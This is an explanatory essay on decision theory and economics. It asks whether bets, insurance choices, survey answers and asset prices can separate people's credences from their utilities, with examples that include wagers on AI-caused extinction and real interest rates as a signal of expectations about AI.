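The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human purposes ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

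It is tempting to say that anyone who takes Yudkowsky's side must think the end of the world at least 50% likely. But this assumes that a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to the pessimist as a dollar now. Let q be the pessimist's credence that the world will end by the deadline, and let d be what a dollar in 2030 is worth to him now if the world survives, compared with a dollar today. If the bet matters to him only for the money, he gains from it when

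200 × (1 − q) × d < 100,

or when (1 − q) × d is less than 1/2.

| What a dollar in 2030 is worth now, if the world survives (d) | Credence above which the pessimist gains |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% |
| $0.80 | 37.5% |
| $0.60 | about 17% |
| less than $0.50 | any credence, even 0 |

An observer who sees the pessimist accept the bet learns something about a product of two factors, as with a protective policy, but here the factors are his credence in survival and his patience. Someone who badly needs cash may take the bet without expecting a disaster.

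If the pessimist can borrow from a bank, his choice between the bet and the loan may reveal nothing about q. Like the bet, a loan provides money now and has to be repaid only if the world survives. Repaying $200 after thirteen years for $100 now means paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Whatever he thinks about AI, the pessimist should prefer the loan if the bank charges less than that, and the bet with Caplan if it charges more.

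The same is true on Caplan's side if he would otherwise have saved the $100. His savings would be as useless to him after the end of the world as his winnings, so he only needs to compare them for the case where the world survives. Caplan describes the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, and says he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. An ordinary bettor would want better terms to cover more ways of losing, but money would be useless to Caplan after any of them.

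The motives are clearer in a larger bet from 2024, described in Vasco Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was no more than five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year.

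They plainly disagreed about AI, but an observer could not tell from the terms by how much. Colbourn said in the comments that he mainly wanted to show publicly how serious he was. He also said banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027. Some commenters thought he could have found a cheaper loan. If he valued the publicity enough, he could have accepted the same terms with a much lower credence in doom.

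Grilo assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year in shares, and calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the promised repayment. He expected about 90%. Treating the missing 10% as his credence in extinction would overstate that credence by a factor of more than 100,000. Nearly all of the 10% must have been for other risks to the repayment, such as Colbourn being unable to pay.

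Caplan (2026) argued in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that people who took their own pessimism about AI seriously would borrow massively and enjoy their last years, and that he had never met one who claimed to do so. This applies the implicit-odds argument to private life. It has some force against someone who is nearly certain that doom is imminent and cares only about her own pleasures. But someone who thinks doom is 50% likely also thinks there is a 50% chance that she will have to live with the debt. Bankruptcy might hurt her far more than a few years of luxury would please her, and she may want to keep her savings and reputation to help prevent the disaster.

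### Bettors who already have something at stake

People also bet on an event to offset the harm it would do them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs* recalls that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes, which he had spent years studying. If they didn't exist, winning the bet would be a small consolation, and if they did, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing. Someone who inferred his beliefs from the bet alone would have thought he doubted that black holes existed.

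De Finetti hoped to avoid the effects of people's attitudes to risk by keeping bets small. For a small enough bet, a curved utility function is nearly straight, so the price of a ticket should be close to the bettor's credence. But Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the bettor's fortune, apart from the bet, must also be independent of the event.

Suppose an airline owner and a vaccine manufacturer will each have $400,000 if there is no pandemic next year. A pandemic would reduce the airline owner's wealth to $100,000 and increase the manufacturer's to $1.6 million. Both think a pandemic is 10% likely. For both, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so it halves when their wealth doubles.

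Suppose each is offered a small ticket that returns $1 in a pandemic. If we count wealth in thousands, an extra dollar in a pandemic has a weight of 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001 for the airline owner, and an extra dollar otherwise has a weight of 0.9 × 1/400 = 0.00225. The most he would pay is 0.001 / 0.00325, or about 31 cents. The same calculation for the manufacturer gives less than 3 cents. An observer who read these prices as probabilities would infer that the airline owner thinks a pandemic is more than ten times as likely as the manufacturer does, even though both put the probability at 10%. Reducing the ticket's payout to a hundredth of a cent wouldn't help, because the prices would shrink in proportion.

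Both could gain if the manufacturer sold pandemic tickets to the airline owner. If they traded until neither could gain any more, both would value a $1 ticket at about 5 cents. That is half the probability they both assign to a pandemic, because a pandemic would more than double their combined wealth. Prices in a larger market can be inaccurate measures of belief for the same reason.

Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) examines three ways of getting a probability from an expert: comparisons with lotteries, tickets like the ones above, and scoring rules, which pay the expert according to the accuracy of the stated probability. If the expert's utility is proportional to money, all three give the expert's true credence. If it isn't, comparisons with lotteries still do, provided the expert has no other stake in the event. When an expert has both a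 curved utility function and another stake, all three can give the wrong answer.

*When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1990) makes a related point. A person's fair odds are those at which she would take either side of a small bet. The airline owner would pay about 31 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a pandemic, and 69 cents for one that pays a dollar if there isn't. These prices add up to a dollar, as probabilities should, and nobody could combine such bets to make him lose for certain, but they still aren't his credences. The paper is mainly about utility that varies with the state, as it does for the downhearted husband, but prior stakes have the same effect on the odds.

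Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the effect of prior stakes in Burkina Faso as part of an experiment with 301 people. They made choices that amounted to stating the probabilities of 30 events, such as two dice adding up to a certain number. The experimenters could calculate the true probabilities, which ran from 3% to 90%. A scoring rule paid participants up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 at the time. Some would also get a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. A cautious person with such a bonus would want the scoring rule to pay more if the event didn't happen, and could arrange this by stating a lower probability.

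Participants with a bonus did state lower probabilities for most events that were more than 25% likely, and the larger bonus generally lowered them further. There was no obvious difference for the least likely events. The effect was smaller than the theory predicted, so an analyst who knew the size of someone's stake and applied the theory mechanically would probably overcorrect. Armantier and Treich point out that outside a laboratory, the analyst usually can't see people's stakes, which are often much larger than any reward for a good prediction.

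An observer with full information about the airline owner's wealth and attitude to risk could work back from 31 cents to 10%. The observer can't correct the devastated husband's bets this way, because a ticket that pays if his wife dies is worth nothing to him, whatever his credence.

### Why prevention is not a bet

Paying to prevent a catastrophe avoids the problem of null events, because the benefit comes in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, and people there can enjoy it.

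Suppose the devastated husband can hire a better surgeon, who would reduce the probability of his wife's death by a fifth. To do so, he must give up something he would have enjoyed before the operation, so he loses it whether she lives or dies. He thinks she is 50% likely to die without the better surgeon, and losing her would be as bad for him as losing $500 (an unrealistically small figure, to keep the arithmetic simple). He should be willing to give up something worth up to 0.5 × 0.2 × $500, or $50, even though he would pay nothing for a ticket that returned $100 if she died.

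However, we can't infer his credence from the $50. A husband who thought his wife's death only 10% likely, but would find it as bad as losing $2,500, would also pay up to 0.1 × 0.2 × $2,500, or $50. If the surgeon could remove half the probability instead of a fifth, both men would pay up to $125. An observer who knows how much the surgeon reduces the probability can infer the product of probability and loss, which is $250 for both husbands, but not either factor separately.

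The same distinction applies to public spending. A reconstruction fund pays out after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the fund is useless however likely extinction is, so a government's failure to set one up is no evidence about how likely it thinks extinction is. Declining to pay for prevention is at least some evidence, because of the decision inequality. Failing to try to prevent extinction is therefore better evidence of disbelief than failing to bet on it.

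But the argument about prevention still requires an estimate of the loss, and for extinction that estimate depends heavily on whom the officials care about. An official who counts only people alive now will put the loss far lower than one who also counts everyone who might have been born later. The first may reject a policy that the second would adopt, even if both think extinction is equally likely.

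## Can richer choices separate probability from utility?

The two husbands who would each pay up to $50 for a better surgeon differ in their credences (50% and 10%) and in how bad they would find their wives' deaths ($500 and $2,500). An observer could tell them apart by asking each man to imagine that his wife had a 50% chance of dying and say what he would pay to lower it to 40%. The first would pay $50 and the second $250. Each answer is a tenth of the man's loss, so the observer can work out both losses, and then both credences from what the men would pay for the better surgeon.

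This works because the question replaces the husband's own credence with a stated probability. Decision theorists have proved theorems that rely on questions like it, and have looked for real choices that would provide the same information.

### Lotteries with stated odds

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed the simplest such theorem in 1981. As Baccelli explains it, the observer first uses ordinary bets to infer the weight of a prize in each state, which is the person's credence in that state times the prize's utility there. For the woman who would need money ten times as much in a catastrophe, a dollar has a weight of 0.526 in the catastrophe and 0.474 otherwise.

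The observer then asks her to rank lotteries with stated probabilities that determine both the state and the prize. One lottery has a 50% chance of the catastrophe with $100 for her, and a 50% chance of no catastrophe with nothing. Another has a 50% chance of the catastrophe with nothing, and a 50% chance of no catastrophe with $1,000. If utility is proportional to money within each state and she is indifferent between these lotteries, a dollar must be worth ten times as much to her in the catastrophe. Her own opinion about how likely the catastrophe is doesn't affect her ranking. The observer can therefore divide the weight on each state by the worth of a dollar in that state to recover her credences.

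| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a dollar in her bets | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| Worth of a dollar in the hypothetical lotteries | 10 | 1 |
| Weight divided by worth | 0.0526 | 0.474 |
| The same, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The division makes sense only if, within each state, she ranks prizes the same way in her answers as in her bets. Otherwise, the observer would be dividing by the wrong utilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the dollar and yen example, proved a similar theorem using imaginary acts in which a random experiment determines both the state and the prize.

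Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a version in 1983 that requires less. The observer picks one set of probabilities for the states, and the chooser ranks only lotteries that share it. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000), this version does not guarantee a unique credence, because the result depends on the observer's arbitrary pick. Suppose the woman treats a dollar as ten times as valuable in the catastrophe when the lotteries make the catastrophe 50% likely, but only five times as valuable when they make it 1% likely. The observer would infer a credence of 0.10 from the first set of answers and 0.18 from the second.

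In the 1981 version, she ranks lotteries with different state probabilities in a single order that must obey the rules of expected utility. The relative worth of a dollar must then be the same whatever the lotteries' odds, so only one credence fits. Karni and Mongin point out that this credence can differ from the one given by Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, even for someone who satisfies all the theorem's axioms. They argue that when the two differ, the 1981 method gives the person's real beliefs. For the woman, it gives her real credence of 0.1 instead of 0.53.

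The method also works for the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands, and it partly works for the devastated one. The observer can ask him to compare "she has died and you have $100" with "she has died and you have nothing". If he would rather have the $100, he ignores bets on her death because he thinks her death impossible. If he is indifferent, he ignores them because money would mean nothing to him, and the observer can get his credence from the questions about the surgeon but not from his bets.

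### Could anyone make these choices?

Baccelli sorts the hypothetical comparisons by how close they are to real choices. If both lotteries use the person's own state probabilities, comparing them is like making an ordinary choice. If both use some other probabilities, she has to say what she would choose if she held different beliefs. If their probabilities differ from each other, there is usually no choice to imagine. A man cannot choose between being certain that his wife has survived and being certain that she has died, yet Karni and Schmeidler's theorem requires a preference between such outcomes.

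So the observer has to ask, and if they trust answers to imaginary questions, they could simply ask for the credence. Baccelli replies that part of the evidence still comes from real bets, so the resulting credence is at least partly one that the person acts on. That is true, but any error in the answers carries over into the inferred credence. If the woman said that a dollar would be worth twenty times as much in the catastrophe, when it would really be worth ten times as much, the observer would put her credence at about 5% instead of 10%.

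People sometimes make real choices between different probabilities of the same event, as when the husband hires a better surgeon or a government adopts a protective policy. Such choices suggest a way to separate credence from utility without imaginary questions.

### Choosers who can change the odds

In decision theory, moral hazard occurs when the chooser's own acts change the probability of the event. It normally makes beliefs harder to infer. An archer who will receive $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose, so his eagerness to take the bet doesn't show that he has poor aim. The economist Jacques Drèze, who used this example, realised around 1960 that the chooser's influence could also help an observer.

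Suppose the archer can miss whenever he likes and hits 80% of the time when he tries. A coin toss will decide whether he gets $100 for a hit or $100 for a miss. If the toss comes before the shot, he can aim accordingly, and his expected winnings are $90. If it comes after, they are $50 whatever he does. His preference for an early toss therefore shows that he thinks he can influence the result, even if the observer can't see where he aims. Anscombe and Aumann had assumed that people don't care whether such a toss happens before or after the true state is known. Drèze weakened this assumption to get his own theorem, which he also presented in *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (1987).

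A person's influence over an outcome can also reveal the stakes. Suppose the archer takes pride in hitting the target, and the observer offers him money for missing it. If trying to hit takes no effort, he will try whenever a hit is worth more to him than the payment. If he stops trying once the payment exceeds $30, a hit must be worth $30 to him. The threshold is the same whether he expects to hit 80% of the time or 20%, so the observer can learn the stakes without knowing his credence.

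The method is easier to apply when the observer can see the actions, as Drèze assumed in a paper published in 2018. Let p be the woman's credence in the catastrophe if she does nothing, and q her credence if she takes some protective measure. A dollar is worth a to her in the catastrophe and b otherwise. Someone offers her a package that pays x dollars in the catastrophe and y dollars otherwise. Its expected utility is

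p × a × x + (1 − p) × b × y

if she does nothing, and the same expression with q in place of p if she protects herself. The difference between the two is

(p − q) × (a × x − b × y).

If p and q differ, she values the package equally with and without protection only when a × x = b × y. If such a package pays $10 in the catastrophe and $100 otherwise, a dollar must be worth ten times as much to her in the catastrophe. The observer can then use her ordinary bets to find p and q.

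Drèze checks whether the package has this property by comparing two coin tosses. One gives her either both protection and the package or neither. The other gives her either protection alone or the package alone. If she is indifferent between the tosses, the package adds the same amount with or without protection. The cost of protection doesn't affect the comparison, because both tosses give her the same chance of paying it.

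Karni develops a related approach in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. In his example, someone gets a cholesterol test, can change his diet and exercise to reduce his risk of a heart attack, and can buy health and life insurance. The person's credences depend on the test result and on what he does about it. Karni looks for payments that would make the person equally well off whatever happened to his health. Drèze's package only has to add the same utility in each state. This requirement is weaker, and more realistic for life insurance, since there may be no payment large enough to make up for dying. Neither approach can use payments to measure how bad human extinction is.

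With more than two states, the observer needs more variation. Drèze's example is a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew would make a broken mast less likely, but he cannot affect whether there is a storm. His choices about the crew can therefore show how much money is worth to him after a broken mast compared with minor damage, but not compared with a calm crossing. Tomorrow's weather forecast makes that last comparison possible, because it will change the probability of a storm, and the observer can see how he plans to respond to each possible forecast. In general, the actions and forecasts together must produce as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Drèze concedes that most situations are unlikely to meet this condition.

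### Would this work for policy?

Governments seem like good candidates for this method because protective policies are meant to change probabilities and usually leave a public record. But besides knowing which policies a government adopted, the observer has to know how officials would value payments that depend on the catastrophe, both with the policy and without it. In principle, a city could reveal this by buying flood insurance before and after building a barrier, but few policies come with bets like these.

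Hidden costs are a more serious problem. If trying to hit the target takes effort, an observer can no longer infer the stakes from the archer's behaviour alone. Let V be the value he places on a hit, M the payment for a miss, h his credence that he will hit if he tries, and c the cost of the effort. He will try if h × (V − M) is greater than c, so he stops trying when M reaches V − c/h. An archer who values a hit at $30 and finds trying effortless stops at $30. An archer who values a hit at $50, expects to hit half the time and would pay $10 to avoid the effort also stops at $30. An observer who can't see the cost can't tell the two apart, and politicians' costs of passing a law are often just as hard to see.

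Baccelli shows that costly influence can even be invisible. Suppose a gambler values a ticket at exactly $25 when it pays $49, $25 or $1, depending on which of three states occurs. She may have no influence and no aversion to risk, with credences of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Or she may be working to make the $49 state more likely, so that the probabilities become 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, at a cost that reduces the utility of x dollars from x to √x. Her expected utility is then

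(12/35) × 7 + (17/35) × 5 + (6/35) × 1 = 5,

which is the utility of $25. If her effort and its cost vary from ticket to ticket in the right way, all her bets will satisfy Savage's postulates, and the observer will have no reason to suspect that she is influencing anything. Baccelli notes that Drèze and Karni both knew unequal costs could defeat the method, but says neither pointed out that this could happen without any violation of the postulates.

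Free actions don't always solve the problem either, as Baccelli (2019) shows in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose a river may flood a city's north bank, its south bank or neither. The city can change the probability of a flood, but only in ways that leave the two banks equally likely to flood. If its credence is 10% for each bank, it would make the same bets as if its credences were 5% for the north and 15% for the south, with money worth twice as much after a northern flood and two-thirds as much after a southern one. A barrier that reduced the 10% credences to 4% would reduce the 5% and 15% credences to 2% and 6%, and the bets would still match. Drèze and his co-author Aldo Rustichini had thought that being able to influence every state, as the city can here, was enough to separate its credences from its utilities.

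Baccelli also objects that the method reveals only credences that depend on what the chooser does. The husband's opinion of his wife's chances if he hires the better surgeon is partly an opinion about his own power to help her. An observer who can't see the actions may be unable to recover what the person believes apart from that influence. The objection matters less for policy, because the p in the decision inequality is already the government's credence if it does nothing, and outsiders can usually see whether it has acted.

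### Is there a true credence to find?

Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between a credence of 0.1 and one of 0.53 is only a matter of convention when no available choice can distinguish them. Edward Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses this disagreement. Constructivists hold that preferences are more basic than probabilities, which are just a convenient way to describe patterns in preferences, so the two descriptions of the woman mean the same thing. Realists hold that credences are psychological states that help to cause preferences, so at most one of the descriptions is right.

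A realist can accept that some changes in the numbers don't matter. We could measure credences from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, or even from 1 to 10 if we adjusted the formula for expected utility to match. On the form of realism Elliott thinks most plausible, these scales are different ways of reporting the same credences. On this view, the rescaling argument's alternative probabilities represent different credences, because they can reverse which of two events is more likely, as they do for the woman.

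The implicit-odds argument depends on realism, which allows for a fact about what officials think even if their choices don't reveal it. If constructivism is right, a government's implied probability only describes its choices, and can't show that officials privately disagree with what they say in public.

The way people rely on experts supports the realist. Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should use the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities. To decide this way, a patient needs to know how likely the doctor thinks a complication is, apart from how much the doctor would mind it. Learning that the doctor's choices fit several probabilities equally well would not help.

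Predicting how someone's choices will change with new information can require separating their credences from their utilities. Suppose two officials would each pay up to $100 billion for a policy that removes 10% of a catastrophe's probability. One puts the probability at 10% and the loss at $10 trillion, and the other puts them at 1% and $100 trillion. If a scientific report then persuades both that the probability is 5%, the first will pay up to $50 billion and the second up to $500 billion. Similarly, Karni argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that an insurer who misjudges a customer's probabilities and utilities may mispredict how he will respond to new information, and may sell him a policy that gives him the wrong incentives. A behaviourist can still argue that the separation is unnecessary when the products of credence and utility are enough to predict choices. Baccelli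 accepts that they often are, but objects that this argument replaces the original question with another one.

Baccelli concludes that when the chooser can't influence the event, any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. The rescaling argument shows that this is true of the downhearted husband. Baccelli argues that it probably also holds for people whose bets violate Savage's postulates. For example, someone might want money in one state, want to be rid of it in another, and be averse to risk in a third. The utilities in these states may have too little in common for an observer to compare bets across them.

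Baccelli later qualified this conclusion for people who don't maximise expected utility. Someone may have several probabilities in mind and judge each option by whichever makes it look worst. If her probabilities for a flood range from 5% to 20%, she will use 20% when she considers buying a house by the river and 5% when she considers a ticket that pays out in a flood. She applies different probabilities to different options without influencing the flood, and an observer may be able to use this variation to separate probability from utility, much as Drèze uses the effects of actions. This requires enough variation, and an assumption that any effect of the state on her utilities is the same for every option. Even then, the range may reflect her caution as well as her beliefs. The method doesn't work for someone who maximises expected utility, as the implicit-odds argument assumes a government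 does.

Robert Nau, another decision theorist, is more sceptical. In a passage Baccelli quotes, he writes that true probability makes sense only if we take it as basic and accept that people disclose it through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Baccelli thinks this goes too far, given the exceptions, but it fairly describes the case of an expected-utility maximiser who can't affect the event.

### When the chooser hasn't decided

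All these methods are harder to use if the chooser has no settled preferences. Savage's first postulate requires a person to rank every pair of acts, but an official may have no definite view about whether a policy is worth $100 billion. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006), Nau dropped this requirement from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem. A set of expected-utility functions then replaces the single one, and the person prefers one act to another only if every function in the set ranks them that way. At least one function combines a probability with a state-independent utility, but the others may involve state-dependent utility. Nau needed a stronger state-independence axiom to ensure that every function in the set uses a state-independent utility.

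Suppose an official would definitely support a policy at $50 billion and definitely reject it at $200 billion, but has no settled preference in between. If the policy would remove 10% of the probability, p × L must be between $500 billion and $2 trillion for every pair that represents her preferences. Suppose she has also said, in answer to hypothetical questions, that the loss would be between $20 trillion and $100 trillion. Her credences can then range from 0.5% to 10%, but not every credence in that range is compatible with every loss in the loss range. A credence of 10% fits only a loss of $20 trillion, because any larger loss would make the policy worth more to her than the $200 billion price she definitely rejects.

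## How have economists separated beliefs from values in real decisions?

Economists who study households have more evidence than an observer of one official, because they can watch thousands of people choose between similar options and question them. Until the 1990s, though, they seldom asked about beliefs. They usually assumed that people know the true probabilities (called rational expectations) and explained the choices by preferences alone.

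Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that this practice had damaged the credibility of economists' findings, because the same choices fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player part of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagined six kinds of proposer, who combine two sets of values with three sets of expectations. With $100 to divide, they would make these offers:

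| Proposer's values | Thinks a tiny offer has a 50% chance and $50 is sure to succeed | Thinks a tiny offer has almost no chance and $50 is sure to succeed | Thinks the chance rises evenly, from 0 for nothing to 100% for the full $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about own money | $25 | $50 | $50 |
| Cares equally about both players' money | $50 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer an even split, and two of those four care only about their own money. An experimenter can't tell from a $50 offer whether the proposer is fair or afraid of being refused.

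### Asking people what they expect

Manski proposed asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. He thought it hopelessly optimistic to assume that people generally know the true probabilities. For example, teenagers deciding whether to go to college have to estimate how much a degree would raise their earnings, which labour economists still debate even with far better data.

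When researchers did ask people for probabilities, only some of the answers were accurate. In a 1994 American survey that Manski describes, men and women on average put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15% to 16%, and 13% to 15% of the next year's sample had none. But they put their chance of being burgled within a year at 16% to 17%, while only 3% to 5% of the next year's sample had been burgled.

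An economist who assumed that householders knew the true burglary rate would therefore misjudge their values. Suppose someone thinks she has a 16% chance of being burgled and pays $80 for a lock that would halve it. The lock cuts her perceived risk by 8 percentage points, so she must value avoiding a burglary at $1,000 or more ($80 / 0.08). If the true rate is 4%, the economist would infer from the same purchase that she values it at $4,000 or more ($80 / 0.02).

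Researchers who ask people about their beliefs still have to trust that the answers describe those beliefs, and Manski acknowledges that the analysis also needs untestable assumptions about how preferences vary from person to person. Some answers are hard to take at face value. American 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before they turned 20 at about 20% on average, while the historical rate was 0.4%. Other people seem to answer "50%" when they have no idea, so Manski suggested letting them give a range.

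### Choosing a contraceptive

Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, applied this approach to birth control. She asked women how likely they thought they were to become pregnant, catch a sexually transmitted disease or have side effects with each method, and recorded which method they used. She then used their choices and stated probabilities to estimate how much weight they gave to each outcome, with a random term for influences the survey missed.

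This is like solving the decision inequality for the stakes. Each woman states the credence and the efficacy herself, so the costs and side effects she accepts show the minimum value she must place on avoiding a pregnancy.

Delavande found that effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. In an earlier version of the study, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, she found that the women's beliefs were about right on average but varied widely. She also asked what they would pay for a method that never failed, and the median answer was very close to the value of avoiding pregnancy that she had estimated from their choices. This agreement is encouraging because the two figures come from different kinds of evidence. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, note that her estimates change if one assumes that all the women held the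 same correct beliefs.

Her sample was small and unusual. Of the 100 women, most were American college students and 97 already used modern contraception. Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective Expectations and Demand for Contraception*, used a similar method in Mozambique with women who did not want a pregnancy within two years. They screened 758 women and found 651 eligible. Respondents expressed probabilities by placing dried beans on a grid, after practising with questions such as how likely they were to go to the market in the next two days.

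Of these women, 40% underestimated the chance of pregnancy without contraception. Someone who inferred the women's wishes from their behaviour might instead have concluded that those who used no contraception didn't much mind becoming pregnant, or couldn't afford to prevent it. Miller and colleagues estimated that correcting the underestimates would raise contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among the women who made them, and by 2.7 points overall. Making contraceptives free and always available without a wait would raise it by only 1.1 points.

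They then tested the model by changing the women's beliefs. At the end of the interview, they told each woman that, on average, 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Among those who had put their own risk below this, the average stated risk rose by 23.5 points, and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model had predicted that a change in belief of this size would raise actual use by 4.8 points. Intending to use contraception is easier than using it, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Still, the experiment changed the women's beliefs without changing their values or options, which an observer of governments can rarely do.

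### Insurance deductibles

A detailed menu of options can sometimes replace some of the questions. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose three deductibles. A deductible is the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays the rest, and a lower one costs more in premiums. The researchers used more than a million yearly records for each type of policy to predict how likely each household was to make a claim. The predicted chance averaged 6.9% for car collisions, 2.1% for other damage to cars and 8.4% for homes.

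A household that pays a lot for a low deductible may be very averse to risk, or it may act as if a claim were more likely than it is. Economists can't distinguish these explanations from one choice between two deductibles, but they can from a menu of three. In the paper's example, a household has a 5% chance of a claim and will pay up to $50 to reduce its deductible from $1,000 to $500. If the household is neutral about risk, it must be acting on a probability of 10%, because 10% of $500 is $50. It would then pay up to $25 to reduce the deductible again, from $500 to $250. If it acts on the correct 5% and is averse to risk, it would pay only up to $18.61 for the second reduction, because risk aversion matters less once the largest possible loss has fallen to $500.

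Barseghyan and colleagues found that households were somewhat averse to risk, but that acting on inflated probabilities explained more of their behaviour, except where insurance claims were most likely.

| Predicted chance of a claim | Probability the household acts on | How much more a dollar would have to be worth after a claim to explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | 4.4 times |
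| 5% | 11.1% | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 15.6% | 1.7 times |

The last column applies the rescaling argument to their estimates. They assume state-independent utility, but money might be worth more after an accident, perhaps because the family also had medical bills. No single multiplier fits all three rows, so a higher value of money can't be the whole explanation unless the need for money depends on the kind of accident. But the menu of deductibles can't rule out a smaller effect.

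Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that a household that acts on an 8% chance of a claim when the true figure is 2% may believe the chance is 8%, or may know it is 2% and give unlikely losses extra weight when it decides. Psychologists call the second possibility probability weighting. Both households would choose the same deductibles at every price. The researchers point out that the difference matters for policy, because teaching people the true risk could help the first household and might do nothing for the second. The study therefore separates risk aversion from the probability a household acts on, but doesn't establish that this probability is the household's credence. Asking households how likely they thought a claim was, as Delavande asked about pregnancy, would have helped.

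### The price of a dollar in a crash

Financial markets price claims on many possible events, and people often read these prices as probabilities. Suppose, ignoring interest, that a claim that pays $1 if the stock market crashes next year costs 15 cents, and a claim that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 85 cents. We can't conclude from these prices alone that investors think a crash is 15% likely.

But the price of a claim that pays in only one state, called a state price, is the state's probability multiplied by what a dollar is worth there, like the weights in the rescaling argument. If a dollar is worth three times as much in the crash as in the other state, we divide the crash claim's 15-cent price by 3 and get 5 cents, compared with 85 cents for the other state. The probability of a crash is then 5 / (5 + 85), or about 5.6%. If a dollar is worth ten times as much in the crash, the probability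 is about 1.7%.

The financial economist Stephen Ross proved in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that, under certain assumptions, prices can reveal both the probabilities and the worth of a dollar. The most important is that a dollar's worth depends only on the economy's current state, not on how it got there. Ross also assumes that the economy moves among a limited number of states with fixed probabilities and can eventually get from any state to any other.

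Suppose we know what the claims would cost this year in a crash as well as in normal times.

| State this year | Price of $1 next year if there is a crash | Price of $1 next year if times are normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 cents | 85 cents |
| Crash | 45 cents | 15 cents |

Each price is the product of a patience factor, the probability of moving from this year's state to next year's, and the value of a dollar in next year's state divided by its value in this year's. There are four prices and four unknowns: the patience factor, the value of a dollar in a crash compared with normal times, and the probability of a crash next year starting from each state. The solution is a patience factor of 0.9, a dollar worth three times as much in a crash, and crash probabilities of 5.6% after a normal year and 50% after a crash. The 15 cents in the first row, for example, is 0.9 × 0.056 × 3. The equations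 have one other solution, but it gives a dollar a negative value in a crash. Ross used a known result about matrices of positive numbers to show that, for any number of states, exactly one solution has all positive values.

In normal times, nobody can observe the prices in the second row. Ross proposed inferring them from options that expire at different dates, a method that works only if the table stays the same from year to year.

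In *Misspecified Recovery* (2016), Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman objected to Ross's main assumption. Many shocks make people permanently richer or poorer, so the worth of a dollar does depend on how the economy reached its current state. Suppose a crash is 5.6% likely every year, whatever happened the year before, and each crash permanently triples the worth of a dollar. After two crashes, a dollar is worth nine times as much as at the start. With a patience factor of 0.9, the claims cost 15 cents and 85 cents in every year, so both rows of the table are the same. Ross's method would then give a dollar the same worth in both states and put the chance of a crash at 15%, which is the naive answer it was designed to correct.

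Borovička and his co-authors showed that, in general, the recovery theorem gives the true probabilities only if events have no permanent effects on the worth of a dollar to investors, and they argued that realistic models of asset prices have large ones. The theorem is therefore a bad fit for a catastrophe from which the economy never returns. It also requires the prices people would quote after the catastrophe, and after human extinction nobody would be left to quote them.

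### Interest rates and AI

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggested using real interest rates to find out what investors expect from AI. The real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is what people must receive to put off spending. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, or if they expect it to kill everyone, because they won't be there to spend the money. The three show that, under standard theory, either expectation should raise real interest rates.

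Suppose, in a simple version of the theory, that people require a yearly return of 1% for impatience, plus 2% for each percentage point of expected growth, plus the yearly probability of extinction.

| Expected growth per year | Probability of extinction per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 3% |
| 3% | 0% | 7% |
| 2% | 2% | 7% |
| 1% | 4% | 7% |

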